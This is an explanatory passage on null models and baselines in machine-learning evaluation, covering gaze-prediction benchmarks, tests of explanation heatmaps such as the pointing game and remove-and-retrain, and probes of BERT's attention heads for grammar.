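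The 2014 analysis also tested a null model that added people's tendency to look near their previous fixation to the baseline. Without using the picture, it scored 1.30 bits, slightly more than eDN and higher than every other model in the analysis. The comparison isn't quite fair to eDN, which did not know where the previous fixation was, but it shows that the baseline depends on which regularities the researcher thinks to include. A model that predicts whole sequences of eye movements needs to be compared with this stronger null, since it could otherwise score better just by predicting locations close to the last fixation.

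### Why the metrics ranked models differently

By 2016 the MIT benchmark scored every model on eight metrics, which often ranked different models first. This was partly because ordinary AUC rewards center bias and shuffled AUC penalizes it. The metrics also treat errors differently. For example, ordinary AUC mostly ignores low values in places where nobody looked, while normalized scanpath saliency counts all of them. It rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values at fixated points. Many researchers concluded that the metrics measure different things and that no model could be best overall.

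*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2018) traced much of the disagreement to researchers submitting the same saliency map for every metric. It proposed separating models, metrics and maps. Under this proposal, a model is a set of probabilities for where people will look, and a metric is a rule for scoring maps. Researchers should use the model's probabilities to derive a different map for each metric.

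An AUC metric tests whether a map ranks a fixated point above a comparison point. Let p be the model's probability for fixations on this picture and q the probability used to draw comparison points. Given two points, A and B, the chance of seeing this pair is p(A) × q(B) if A is the fixation and q(A) × p(B) if B is. A is the better choice whenever p(A)/q(A) is larger than p(B)/q(B), so the best map is p divided by q. Ordinary AUC draws comparison points evenly, which makes q constant and the best map simply p. Shuffled AUC draws them from the center bias, so the best map is p divided by the center bias.

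In the nine-cell picture, this division gives 4 to the face, 1 to the center and 0.57 to each of the other cells. The resulting map ranks the face above the center and has a shuffled AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the undivided probabilities and 0.61 for the face alone. Its ordinary AUC falls slightly, from 0.74 to 0.73. The divided and undivided maps come from the same model, so the penalty for center bias applied to the submitted map rather than to the information in the model.

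Different maps score best on other metrics. The plain probabilities score best on information gain and normalized scanpath saliency, while a blurred version scores best on metrics that compare the map with a blurred picture of the fixations. Kümmerer and colleagues checked this with fixations simulated from a known distribution, so the perfect model was known. They made five maps from it and scored them on seven metrics. Each map scored best on exactly the metrics for which they had derived it, so none was best on all seven.

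They then compared six real models on the photographs of MIT1003. The rankings conflicted when every metric used the models' original maps, but all seven metrics produced the same ranking, with DeepGaze II first, when each used a suitable map. The same group had earlier adjusted every model's scale and smoothing to maximize information gain, which removed much of the disagreement but still left models with needlessly low scores on most metrics.

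The method assumes that the model's probabilities are good. AIM, for instance, got a better scanpath score with a blurred map than with the one the theory recommends, because blurring improves its predictions. The six models also ranged from a hand-designed one to what was then the state of the art, and metrics are more likely to rank models the same way when the differences between them are large. Even so, the result means that a conflict between metrics may show only that a model's designers submitted the wrong kind of map. Shuffled AUC is still suitable for estimating how a model would do in a setting with a different center bias.

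### Scores that drop on new datasets

Even with corrected metrics, a model's benchmark score did not show how well it would predict gaze outside that benchmark. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* examined this in 2025 using five large collections of photographs and eye movements. A model trained on one collection and tested on another had an information gain more than 40% lower than that of a model trained on all five. Training on four collections and testing on the fifth still left 58% of that gap.

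Much of the remainder came from differences between the experiments. The researchers gave their model fewer than 20 adjustable numbers for each dataset. These set the shape and strength of the center bias, the sizes of object that matter, how far fixations scatter around an object, and how strongly gaze concentrates on the most attractive places. They left the rest of the network alone, more than 26,000 trained parameters, and fitted only these few to the new dataset. The averages over the five datasets were:

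| Training | Information gain (bits) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The four other datasets | 0.772 | 0.876 |
| The four others, then the few dataset settings | 0.972 | 0.886 |
| All five datasets | 1.034 | 0.891 |

Fitting the settings closed 76% of the gap between the top and bottom rows, and about 50 pictures gave nearly the full benefit. Center bias and the weights for object size contributed most, and about equally, although the contributions varied a lot between datasets.

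The penalty in the nine-cell example explains why center bias matters so much here. Information gain compares a model with the center bias of the new dataset, but the model carries over the center bias of the old ones, and on average this mismatch lowers its score. Part of the 40% drop therefore comes from a wrong prior and is weak evidence about how well the model predicts gaze from image content. Fitting the center bias to the new dataset before testing can reduce the problem. The table also shows that AUC barely reflects these differences, since from the bottom row to the top it falls by less than 2%, while information gain falls by a quarter.

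### Ceilings that were too low

The 2025 model also scored above the estimated ceiling on several datasets. On COCO-Freeview, one of the benchmark's three test sets, it reached 1.07 bits, while the ceiling estimated from other observers was 0.87. A model can't predict people better than people's own agreement allows, so the estimate must have been too low.

*Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) traces the fault to how researchers turn fixations into a map. The usual method places a blur of fixed width on every fixation and adds up the blurs. With perhaps 15 viewers per picture, a wide blur smears the tight cluster on a small face, and a narrow one leaves gaps where a few people looked at the background. The new method uses a narrower blur where fixations are denser. It then mixes in the center bias, a uniform map and the predictions of the 2025 gaze model, and sets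 the proportions for each picture by how well the mixture predicts a viewer whose fixations it has not used.

Against the new ceilings, the best model scores 1.26 of a possible 1.45 bits on the 300 MIT photographs, 0.52 of 0.59 on CAT2000, and 1.07 of 1.14 on COCO-Freeview. On average, it captures 87% to 94% of the possible gain over the center bias, compared with 34% for the best model of 2014 on a similar set of photographs. But it fell 0.84 to 1.0 bits short on its six worst pictures, two of which were paintings. *AVAtt* found a similar weakness with its paintings, where the best model's maps correlated at 0.695 with human fixations, compared with 0.807 for a map from other viewers.

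Agrawal and colleagues defend including a gaze model in the ceiling for gaze models, which looks circular, on the grounds that the model contributes what it learned from other pictures, which a few viewers of one picture can't supply, and that testing on an unused viewer keeps the estimate from being inflated. The model had seen some of the test viewers' fixations on other pictures during training, but removing that advantage moved the ceiling by only 0.014 bits. This answers the charge of cheating, but because the mixture can rely entirely on the gaze model, it will hardly ever score below it, so comparing the two can no longer reveal that the ceiling is too low, as it did with the old one. The new ceiling is best read as the highest level of prediction anyone has shown to be possible so far.

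A ceiling can also be too high. Some benchmarks combine all viewers' fixations into one map and then score the map on those same fixations, so each fixation helps to predict itself. Agrawal and colleagues found that this raises the ceiling by 0.30 to 0.35 bits, about as much as all their improvements combined. They also credit *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* with showing that AUC needs about 20 viewers for a stable ceiling.

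### A null model for motion

For video, a null model should include more than center bias. Video gaze models have components for following events from frame to frame, and a benchmark meant to test these components needs a baseline that uses the image content but not the motion. Researchers built such a model in 2020 and ran it on LEDOV, a popular set of 538 videos. They reported that it captured at least 75% of the information that gaze models could explain, and it beat the video models of the time.

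Agrawal, Wanner and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Forward with Video Saliency*, repeated the test with newer models and a better ceiling, and added a new dataset, SalTempto. It consists of 224 one-minute clips, each showing an action together with what leads up to it and what follows. The table gives the share of the room between center bias and ceiling that each predictor captured. The middle row is a control, in which the researchers fed the best video model one frame over and over, so that nothing moved:

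| Predictor | LEDOV | SalTempto |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-blind model | 56% | 13% |
| Best video model, one frame repeated | 64% | 33% |
| Best video model | 75% | 58.5% |

Most of a 75% score on LEDOV is available from still frames, so the score is not strong evidence that a model follows events. Motion makes a much larger difference on SalTempto. The control is the more exact null model because it has the same network and training as the full model and lacks only the motion. It suggests that about 25 of the 45 points between the top and bottom rows on SalTempto come from motion, and the other 20 from a better reading of single frames. The true share for motion could be lower, since a network trained on moving video may do unusually badly on a frozen one. The SalTempto figures also come from only 20 clips, which the researchers kept out of training.

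The motion-blind model's share on LEDOV fell from at least 75% in 2020 to 56% in 2026 because the ceiling changed. The older ceiling used only the fixations of other viewers, who supply about 30 milliseconds of gaze per frame. The newer one also uses center bias and the predictions of the best video model. Such a percentage depends on both the floor and the ceiling, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

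## Explanation heatmaps scored on where the object is

The simplest explanation heatmap of a classifier's decision shows the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the score for "dog" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods hide parts of the picture and record how far the score drops, or trace the score backward through the layers of the network. Since nobody knows which pixels mattered, many benchmarks check the heatmap against the position of the labeled object. A rule that always points at the middle of the picture can score well on these benchmarks, as the central blob did in tests of gaze models.

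### The pointing game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known test of this kind, the pointing game. The experimenter names an object in the photograph, say a bicycle, and the heatmap method produces a map for "bicycle". If the brightest pixel lies on a labeled bicycle, or within 15 pixels of one, the map scores a hit. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the object categories. Because the experimenter supplies the correct category, the score does not penalize a classifier that would have named the wrong object.

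The photographs came from two public collections, 4,952 from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, where objects are smaller. Zhang and colleagues also reported a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. They included the center of the image as a baseline. These are the accuracies, in percent, for heatmaps of a classifier called GoogleNet:

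| Method | VOC, all | VOC, hard | COCO, all | COCO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the center | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

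The gradient's accuracy of 79.3% is less than 10 points above that of the center baseline, which doesn't use the image. On an older classifier, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on VOC, below the center baseline.

Methods score lower on the hard subset than on the full set mostly because the object is less often in the middle of the image, so they lose points they had been getting for central objects. On VOC, the best method drops from 85.1% to 72.3%, but its skill score against the center rule barely changes, from 0.51 to 0.52, and the gradient's goes from 0.32 to 0.33. On COCO, each method's skill score is the same on both sets, 0.36 for the best method and 0.21 for the gradient.

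Pointing at the center is a fairly weak null model because it ignores the picture. A stronger one would point at the most prominent object, whatever category the experimenter named, and would do very well on photographs of a single object. Some real methods come close to this. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps changed little with the category requested. The contrastive method in the table addresses this by subtracting the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes a zebra standing next to the elephant from the map. On the hard VOC images, the subtraction raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3%.

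*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) reran the pointing game with new implementations. Always pointing to the center of the image scored 69.6% on VOC and 27.8% on COCO. With a newer classifier, ResNet50, the contrastive method reached 90.7% and 58.5%, and Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines gradients with the network's last feature maps, reached 90.4% and 57.3%. Both beat the center baseline comfortably. Deconvolution scored only 67.5% on VOC with the classifier VGG16. Zhang and colleagues had measured 75.5% with an improved version of the method, so a change of implementation moved it from above the baseline to below it.

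### The localization methods that followed CAM

Computer-vision researchers also use heatmaps for weakly supervised object localization. They train a classifier on category labels alone, then draw a box around the bright part of its heatmap, which saves paying people to draw boxes on the training images. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), dates from 2016 and scores each location in a picture by applying the classifier's last layer there. CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's head, so later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object, for example by hiding parts of the training images. Their designers reported large gains, from 49.4% to 62.3% on the CUB bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

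*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh et al., 2020) traced much of this progress to how researchers had run the tests. Turning a heatmap into a box requires a cutoff, and many papers used 20% of the maximum. A more spread-out map gives a larger box at that cutoff, even if it would do no better than CAM at its own best cutoff. The newer methods also had more settings, which their designers had chosen using labeled boxes, in some cases those of the test set.

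The new protocol gave every method the same data: a large training set with only category labels, a small separate set with boxes or outlines for choosing settings (10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB), and a test set. Choe and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, on three network architectures and three datasets, and scored each map at its best cutoff. On ImageNet and CUB, a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. OpenImages has exact outlines, so its score was the average precision over pixels. The null model was a round blob in the middle of the image.

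| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.7 |
| CAM (2016) | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Best of five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| Few-shot training | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

The paper gives the blob's mean as 52.3, but the blob's three scores average 52.7. None of the five later methods improved much on CAM. Their means ranged from 1.1 points below CAM's to 0.2 above it, and no method was best on all three datasets. CAM scored 11 points above the blob, a skill score of about 0.23. On CUB, 66% of the random settings produced a localizer worse than the blob.

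For the bottom row, Choe and colleagues trained a simple network directly on the small set of labeled images that the other methods had used for choosing settings. It beat CAM on all three datasets, needing one or two labeled images per class on CUB and OpenImages and eight to ten on ImageNet. Few-shot training is a simple competitor rather than a null model, since it uses the image and learns from boxes. Losing to it undercuts the case for these heatmap methods, which was that they made labeled boxes unnecessary, but doesn't show that heatmaps lack information about objects. CUB also exaggerates the gap. Every picture there shows a bird, so one image for each of 200 species gives the network 200 examples of what a bird looks like, while a classifier that only has to tell species apart never needs to separate bird from background.

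### An average lesion as the null model

Outside ordinary photography, the center of the image is not always the best guess for where the object is. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) built a position prior for chest X-rays by averaging all the lesion outlines in its training and validation data, and used the result as the "heatmap" for every test patient. Hayes and Henderson had built their null for gaze models in a similar way, but by averaging a model's maps rather than the correct answers.

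One dataset marked pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) with exact outlines, and the other marked pneumonia with boxes. The test X-rays included 246 with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the lesion, recall is the share of the lesion that the map highlights, and the area summarizes precision over all cutoffs. Arun and colleagues preferred it to AUC because lesions are small, and ruling out the many easy healthy pixels raises AUC a lot.

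| Area under the precision-recall curve | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average lesion | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find lesions | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of eight heatmap methods, only XRAI beat the average lesion. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two were statistically level with it, and the other four methods were significantly worse. On pneumonia all seven scored below it. The supplement gives AUC for every method:

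| AUC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average lesion | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.624 |
| Gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.687 | 0.763 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.669 | 0.787 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.640 | 0.608 |

The average lesion has an advantage over the heatmaps because it comes from thousands of expert outlines and boxes, while the classifier learned only from yes-or-no labels. A heatmap that scores lower may still contain information about the individual patient, as AIM's gaze maps did. But a doctor using one of these seven maps to find pneumonia would do better with a fixed drawing of where pneumonia usually is.

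Arun and colleagues also made heatmaps of the X-rays using a network with random weights. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the lesions better with the random network than with the trained one. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did about equally well with both. For these four methods, whatever accuracy the maps had did not come from what the classifier had learned.

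### Edge detectors and random networks

The random network was already a known control. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that the output of an edge detector looks strikingly like the heatmaps of some popular methods. An edge detector is a simple filter that marks where brightness changes sharply, and it uses no classifier or training data. When it traces the outline of a bird, a person can easily believe that the classifier looked at the bird.

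"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the new heatmap with the original at each stage. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what a bird is, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on correct labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same however many layers were random, so they cannot help find a fault in the weights.

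Some of the objections to the test can be made from its own results. How much a map changes depends on how one compares the two versions. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had become random, and a rank correlation that ignored plus and minus signs stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies a gradient term by the pixel values, so the image stays visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. Integrated gradients therefore seems to pass the test only when the comparison includes the signs.

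Even a random network processes the picture in small neighboring patches, and a handwritten digit on an empty background gives it only one thing to respond to. Some similarity between the maps therefore doesn't show a flaw in the method.

Researchers must also choose a pass mark. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps from the trained and the random network were less alike than its maps for two random patients. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passed with a similarity of 0.355 against a limit of 0.359, and the plain gradient failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Adebayo and colleagues found the reverse, but the margins here are so small that neither the pass nor the failure means much. XRAI, the method that located lesions best, clearly failed with 0.814 against 0.631. Its maps from the random network were much the same as those from the trained one. XRAI divides the image into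 regions before scoring them, which probably helps it follow the shape of a lesion and also makes it less dependent on the network.

Failing this test can disqualify a heatmap method, but passing it does little by itself to show that the heatmaps are right. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because its output would change completely with the weights.

### Removing pixels and retraining

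Other tests use the classifier's output instead of the labeled object's location. In a deletion test, the researcher overwrites the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score falls. But an image with grayed-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may fail for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. Their test, remove-and-retrain, replaces the pixels the heatmap ranks highest in every training and test image with the average color, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmap found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. The heatmap should also beat two controls, a random ranking of the pixels and an edge detector.

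The random ranking showed why retraining was necessary. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues showed the same effect in an artificial example with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information. They removed the 12 useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, which made the order look good, but with retraining it didn't move until the useless inputs were gone.

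On three large image collections, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, clearly beat it. Ordinary SmoothGrad also averages noisy copies but did worse than a single heatmap.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because neighboring pixels carry much the same information and a retrained network can often recover the information in the removed pixels. The test also examines new networks rather than the one the heatmap was meant to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that rankings based on this test alone can mislead, since the results partly reflect the structure of the data. It recommends also reporting how much each heatmap varies from pixel to pixel. That suggests a stricter null than removing scattered random pixels, such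 as using a heatmap from a different image, which would remove patches of similar size and shape.

Deletion tests without retraining remain among the most common, and their results depend on what replaces the pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 methods with different fillings, such as zeros, noise and local averages, and the ranking changed with the filling. (Their "baseline" is the filling, not a trivial rule.) A linear model whose output is the sum of wᵢxᵢ shows why. Setting input i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the gradient times the input scores best. Adding random noise to input i in the same model changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, whatever the value of xᵢ, so the plain gradient scores best.

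Insertion tests, which start from a blank image and add the top-ranked pixels first, gave steadier rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the classifier's training data.

### Finding the object and explaining the classifier

Benchmarks based on the object's position measure whether a heatmap finds the object, not whether it shows what the classifier used, and a heatmap can do either without the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example among the typical failures of their own method. Their heatmap for "sink" marked the faucet, because faucets and sinks usually appear together. The pointing game counts this as a miss, but if the classifier did recognize sinks by their faucets, the heatmap correctly showed what it used.

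Choe and colleagues illustrate the conflict with photographs of ducks, in which water can be better evidence for the label "duck" than the duck's feet are. A heatmap that faithfully showed this evidence would rate the water above the feet, and they prove that no cutoff could then separate the duck from its background. A more serious case comes from medicine, where doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube and a classifier may learn to rely on the tube. Most of the tube can lie outside the lesion's outline, so a heatmap that exposed this shortcut would lose points.

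*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) offers a limited defense of the pointing game. Existing methods score highly, which suggests that classifiers mostly rely on the objects themselves, so a useful new method should score nearly as well. This argument is reasonable for good classifiers and ordinary photographs, but it fails for a classifier that gets the right answer from the background, and such classifiers are a main reason for wanting heatmaps. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with a test of whether altering the marked regions affects the classifier. If a map passes the alteration test but misses the object, the classifier may work in an unexpected way.

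The opposite failure, where the heatmap looks right but the prediction is wrong, is harder to notice. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that the AUC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Experts had trouble telling which images had been altered. A radiologist who relied on the heatmap would have had no warning that the diagnosis had become less reliable.

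Recent evaluations tend to treat the two questions separately. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the pointing game to test plausibility, meaning agreement with human labels, and reports deletion scores beside it. It still lists the center baseline, which scores 27.8% on the pointing game. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the random-weights test on a newer type of network and concludes from the large changes in its maps that they show what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

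Medical papers now control for position more carefully, but their null models are still weak. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a 2026 paper, measures the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the tumor in 47 patients and compares it with the tumor's share of the image, which is what an even map would score. It also runs deletion, insertion and random-weights tests. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* scores heatmaps of the retina with ordinary AUC but excludes the black border around the eye, so a map can't raise its score by avoiding the border. It separately tests whether the marked areas drive the prediction. The null in both papers treats every remaining position as equally likely. An average lesion map, which Arun and colleagues used in 2020, would also account for where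 lesions usually occur.

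## Attention heads and probes scored on grammar

A word's position predicts its grammatical role. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which every word but one depends on another word, called its parent. In "The dog chased a cat", "the" and "a" depend on the nouns after them, and the two nouns depend on "chased" as its subject and object. Language models learn from plain text, without seeing these trees. To find out whether they represent grammar anyway, researchers look inside the models for structures that match trees drawn by people. But English words are often next to their parents, so a rule that uses only word positions also matches many of these trees.

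### Attention heads against a fixed distance

BERT, an early language model from Google, contains *attention heads*, components that set how much each word draws on the others when the model updates its internal description of a sentence. For each word, a head assigns weights across the sentence that add up to 1. If a head consistently gives most of a determiner's weight to its noun, it might be tracking that relation.

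*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT's 144 attention heads on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. It treated the word each head attended to most as that head's prediction, and compared the best head for each grammatical relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

A rule that places a word's parent at a fixed distance does well on a grammatical relation when few words come between the two related words. In "The dog chased a cat", the rule "the parent of a determiner is the next word" is right for both "the" and "a", and "the parent of an object is two words back" is right for "cat". In "The dog chased a small cat", the first rule wrongly attaches "a" to "small", and the second wrongly attaches "cat" to "a".

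Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar comparison on other English text with a larger version of BERT, which has 384 heads. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Relation | Best head (Clark) | Fixed distance (Clark) | Best head (Htut) | Fixed distance (Htut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
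| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Noun before a noun ("stock market") | 70.4 | 70.2 | | |

In the first study, the heads for determiners and objects have skill scores of 0.88 and 0.78, so they clearly track something that distance doesn't capture. The head for nouns before nouns is 12 points more accurate than the subject head, but its skill score is only 0.01 because counting words gives nearly the same accuracy.

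Picking the best of 144 or 384 heads can raise the score by chance. Htut and colleagues checked this with a randomly initialized BERT. Its best heads reached only 11% to 22%, so selection doesn't explain the results.

For whole sentences, the null model is a right-branching tree, which makes each word depend on the next one. It gets three of the four links in "The dog chased a cat", missing only the one from "cat" to "chased". On the newspaper text it scored 26.3%, and BERT's best single head scored 34.5%. Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's weights. Most of the trained models scored only slightly higher than the right-branching tree, even though their method, unlike the baseline, was given the root word. Neither study found a head that can parse whole sentences, though some heads specialize in one relation.

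The heads might still encode a tree between them. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's parent from all 144 heads together, plus a standard vector of numbers for each word:

| Input to the classifier | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| BERT's attention and word vectors | 77% |
| BERT's attention alone | 61% |
| Distances and word vectors, no attention | 58% |
| Attention from a BERT with random weights, and word vectors | 30% |
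| Right-branching tree (no classifier) | 26% |

The null model that scored 58% is the strongest here because it uses the words and the distances between them and lacks only BERT's attention. The full classifier has a skill score of 0.45 against this null model, compared with 0.67 against the random BERT. Reporting only the comparison with the random BERT would have made the attention heads look better than they are.

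### Control tasks and selectivity

The classifier in the table is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internals. Most probes use *activations*, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. A high score may reflect what the probe learned about grammar from its training examples rather than what the network already represented.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real ones, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurs. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags, which it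 can learn only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

For a second task, finding a word's parent, the control gave each distinct word one of three random behaviors: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT:

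| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | Large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | Small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Finding the parent | Bilinear (no hidden layer) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding the parent | Large hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A probe with a large hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate than a linear probe at tagging parts of speech, but 21.6 points more accurate at memorizing random tags. Its small gain in tagging is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech better than the linear probe suggests. Dropout, the most common way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. Choosing a probe is harder when the task is to find each word's parent in a syntax tree, because the more powerful probe gained 3.3 points on the real task.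 Hewitt and Liang accept that a simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about trees.

Selectivity resembles lift, but it is the difference between accuracies on two different tasks. A null model for tagging would have to predict the real tags, for example by always giving a word its most common tag. A selectivity of −0.7 means that the probe learned an arbitrary rule about words slightly better than it learned grammar, not that a null model outperformed the probe at grammar.

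*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports odd selectivity scores. Selectivity was negative throughout the model's training for the length and depth of dependencies in the tree. These properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so they were harder to predict than random labels tied to words. For statistics about word sequences, the test contained only sequences absent from the probe's training data, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorize and scored below zero on the measure used. Subtracting that negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

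### Probes on untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with a random one. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes on a randomly initialized LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. These probes came within 3 points of the best trained model on part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbors.

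An untrained network scrambles its input but doesn't discard it, so Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were recovering the neighboring words and memorizing which tags went with them. The untrained network's activations did reveal neighboring words better than those of any trained model. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, leaving much less to memorize from, the untrained network scored below a rule that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on the first task and 9 on the second.

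Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls. A linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Training barely changed accuracy but raised selectivity from 20.6 to 31.4. The probe had more trouble recovering individual words from ELMo but predicted the tags just as well, so it was probably relying on something other than word identity.

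### The objection to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks punish memorization. The ideal solver of the tagging control is a lookup table that returns the tag it saw with a word in training, and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors bad memorizers, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also reject the distinction between reading an answer from the activations and learning the task, because no probe can extract information that isn't there. They recommend using the best probe available and measuring how much uncertainty about the label it removes:

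gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

T is the label and R the activations. The control function c strips away the context and leaves only a fixed vector for the word. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, which Pimentel and colleagues estimated with trained probes. For English they found:

| | Before any input | Word vector | BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
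| Type of relation to the parent | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

They divided BERT's gain over a simple baseline by the uncertainty before any input and concluded that BERT adds at most 12%. Dividing the gain by the uncertainty left after using the baseline's word vectors, as a skill score does, gives 0.41 for parts of speech and 0.55 for relations. By this measure, BERT removed more than half of the remaining uncertainty about relations, which is a much more favorable summary of the same data. The part-of-speech result was weaker in other languages, and BERT beat the word vectors in only 5 of the 11 languages tested.

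In some languages the estimated gain was negative. In theory this is impossible, because the activations also identify the word, but real probes learn from limited data and don't extract everything. The theory's larger problem, which Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, is that a sentence already contains all the information about its own grammar, so BERT's activations can't contain more. A perfect probe would measure how much context matters in English and reveal nothing about BERT. A model can make the information easier to extract, but their measure does not capture that.

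*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. A sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p. If the activations make the task easy, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the message is short.

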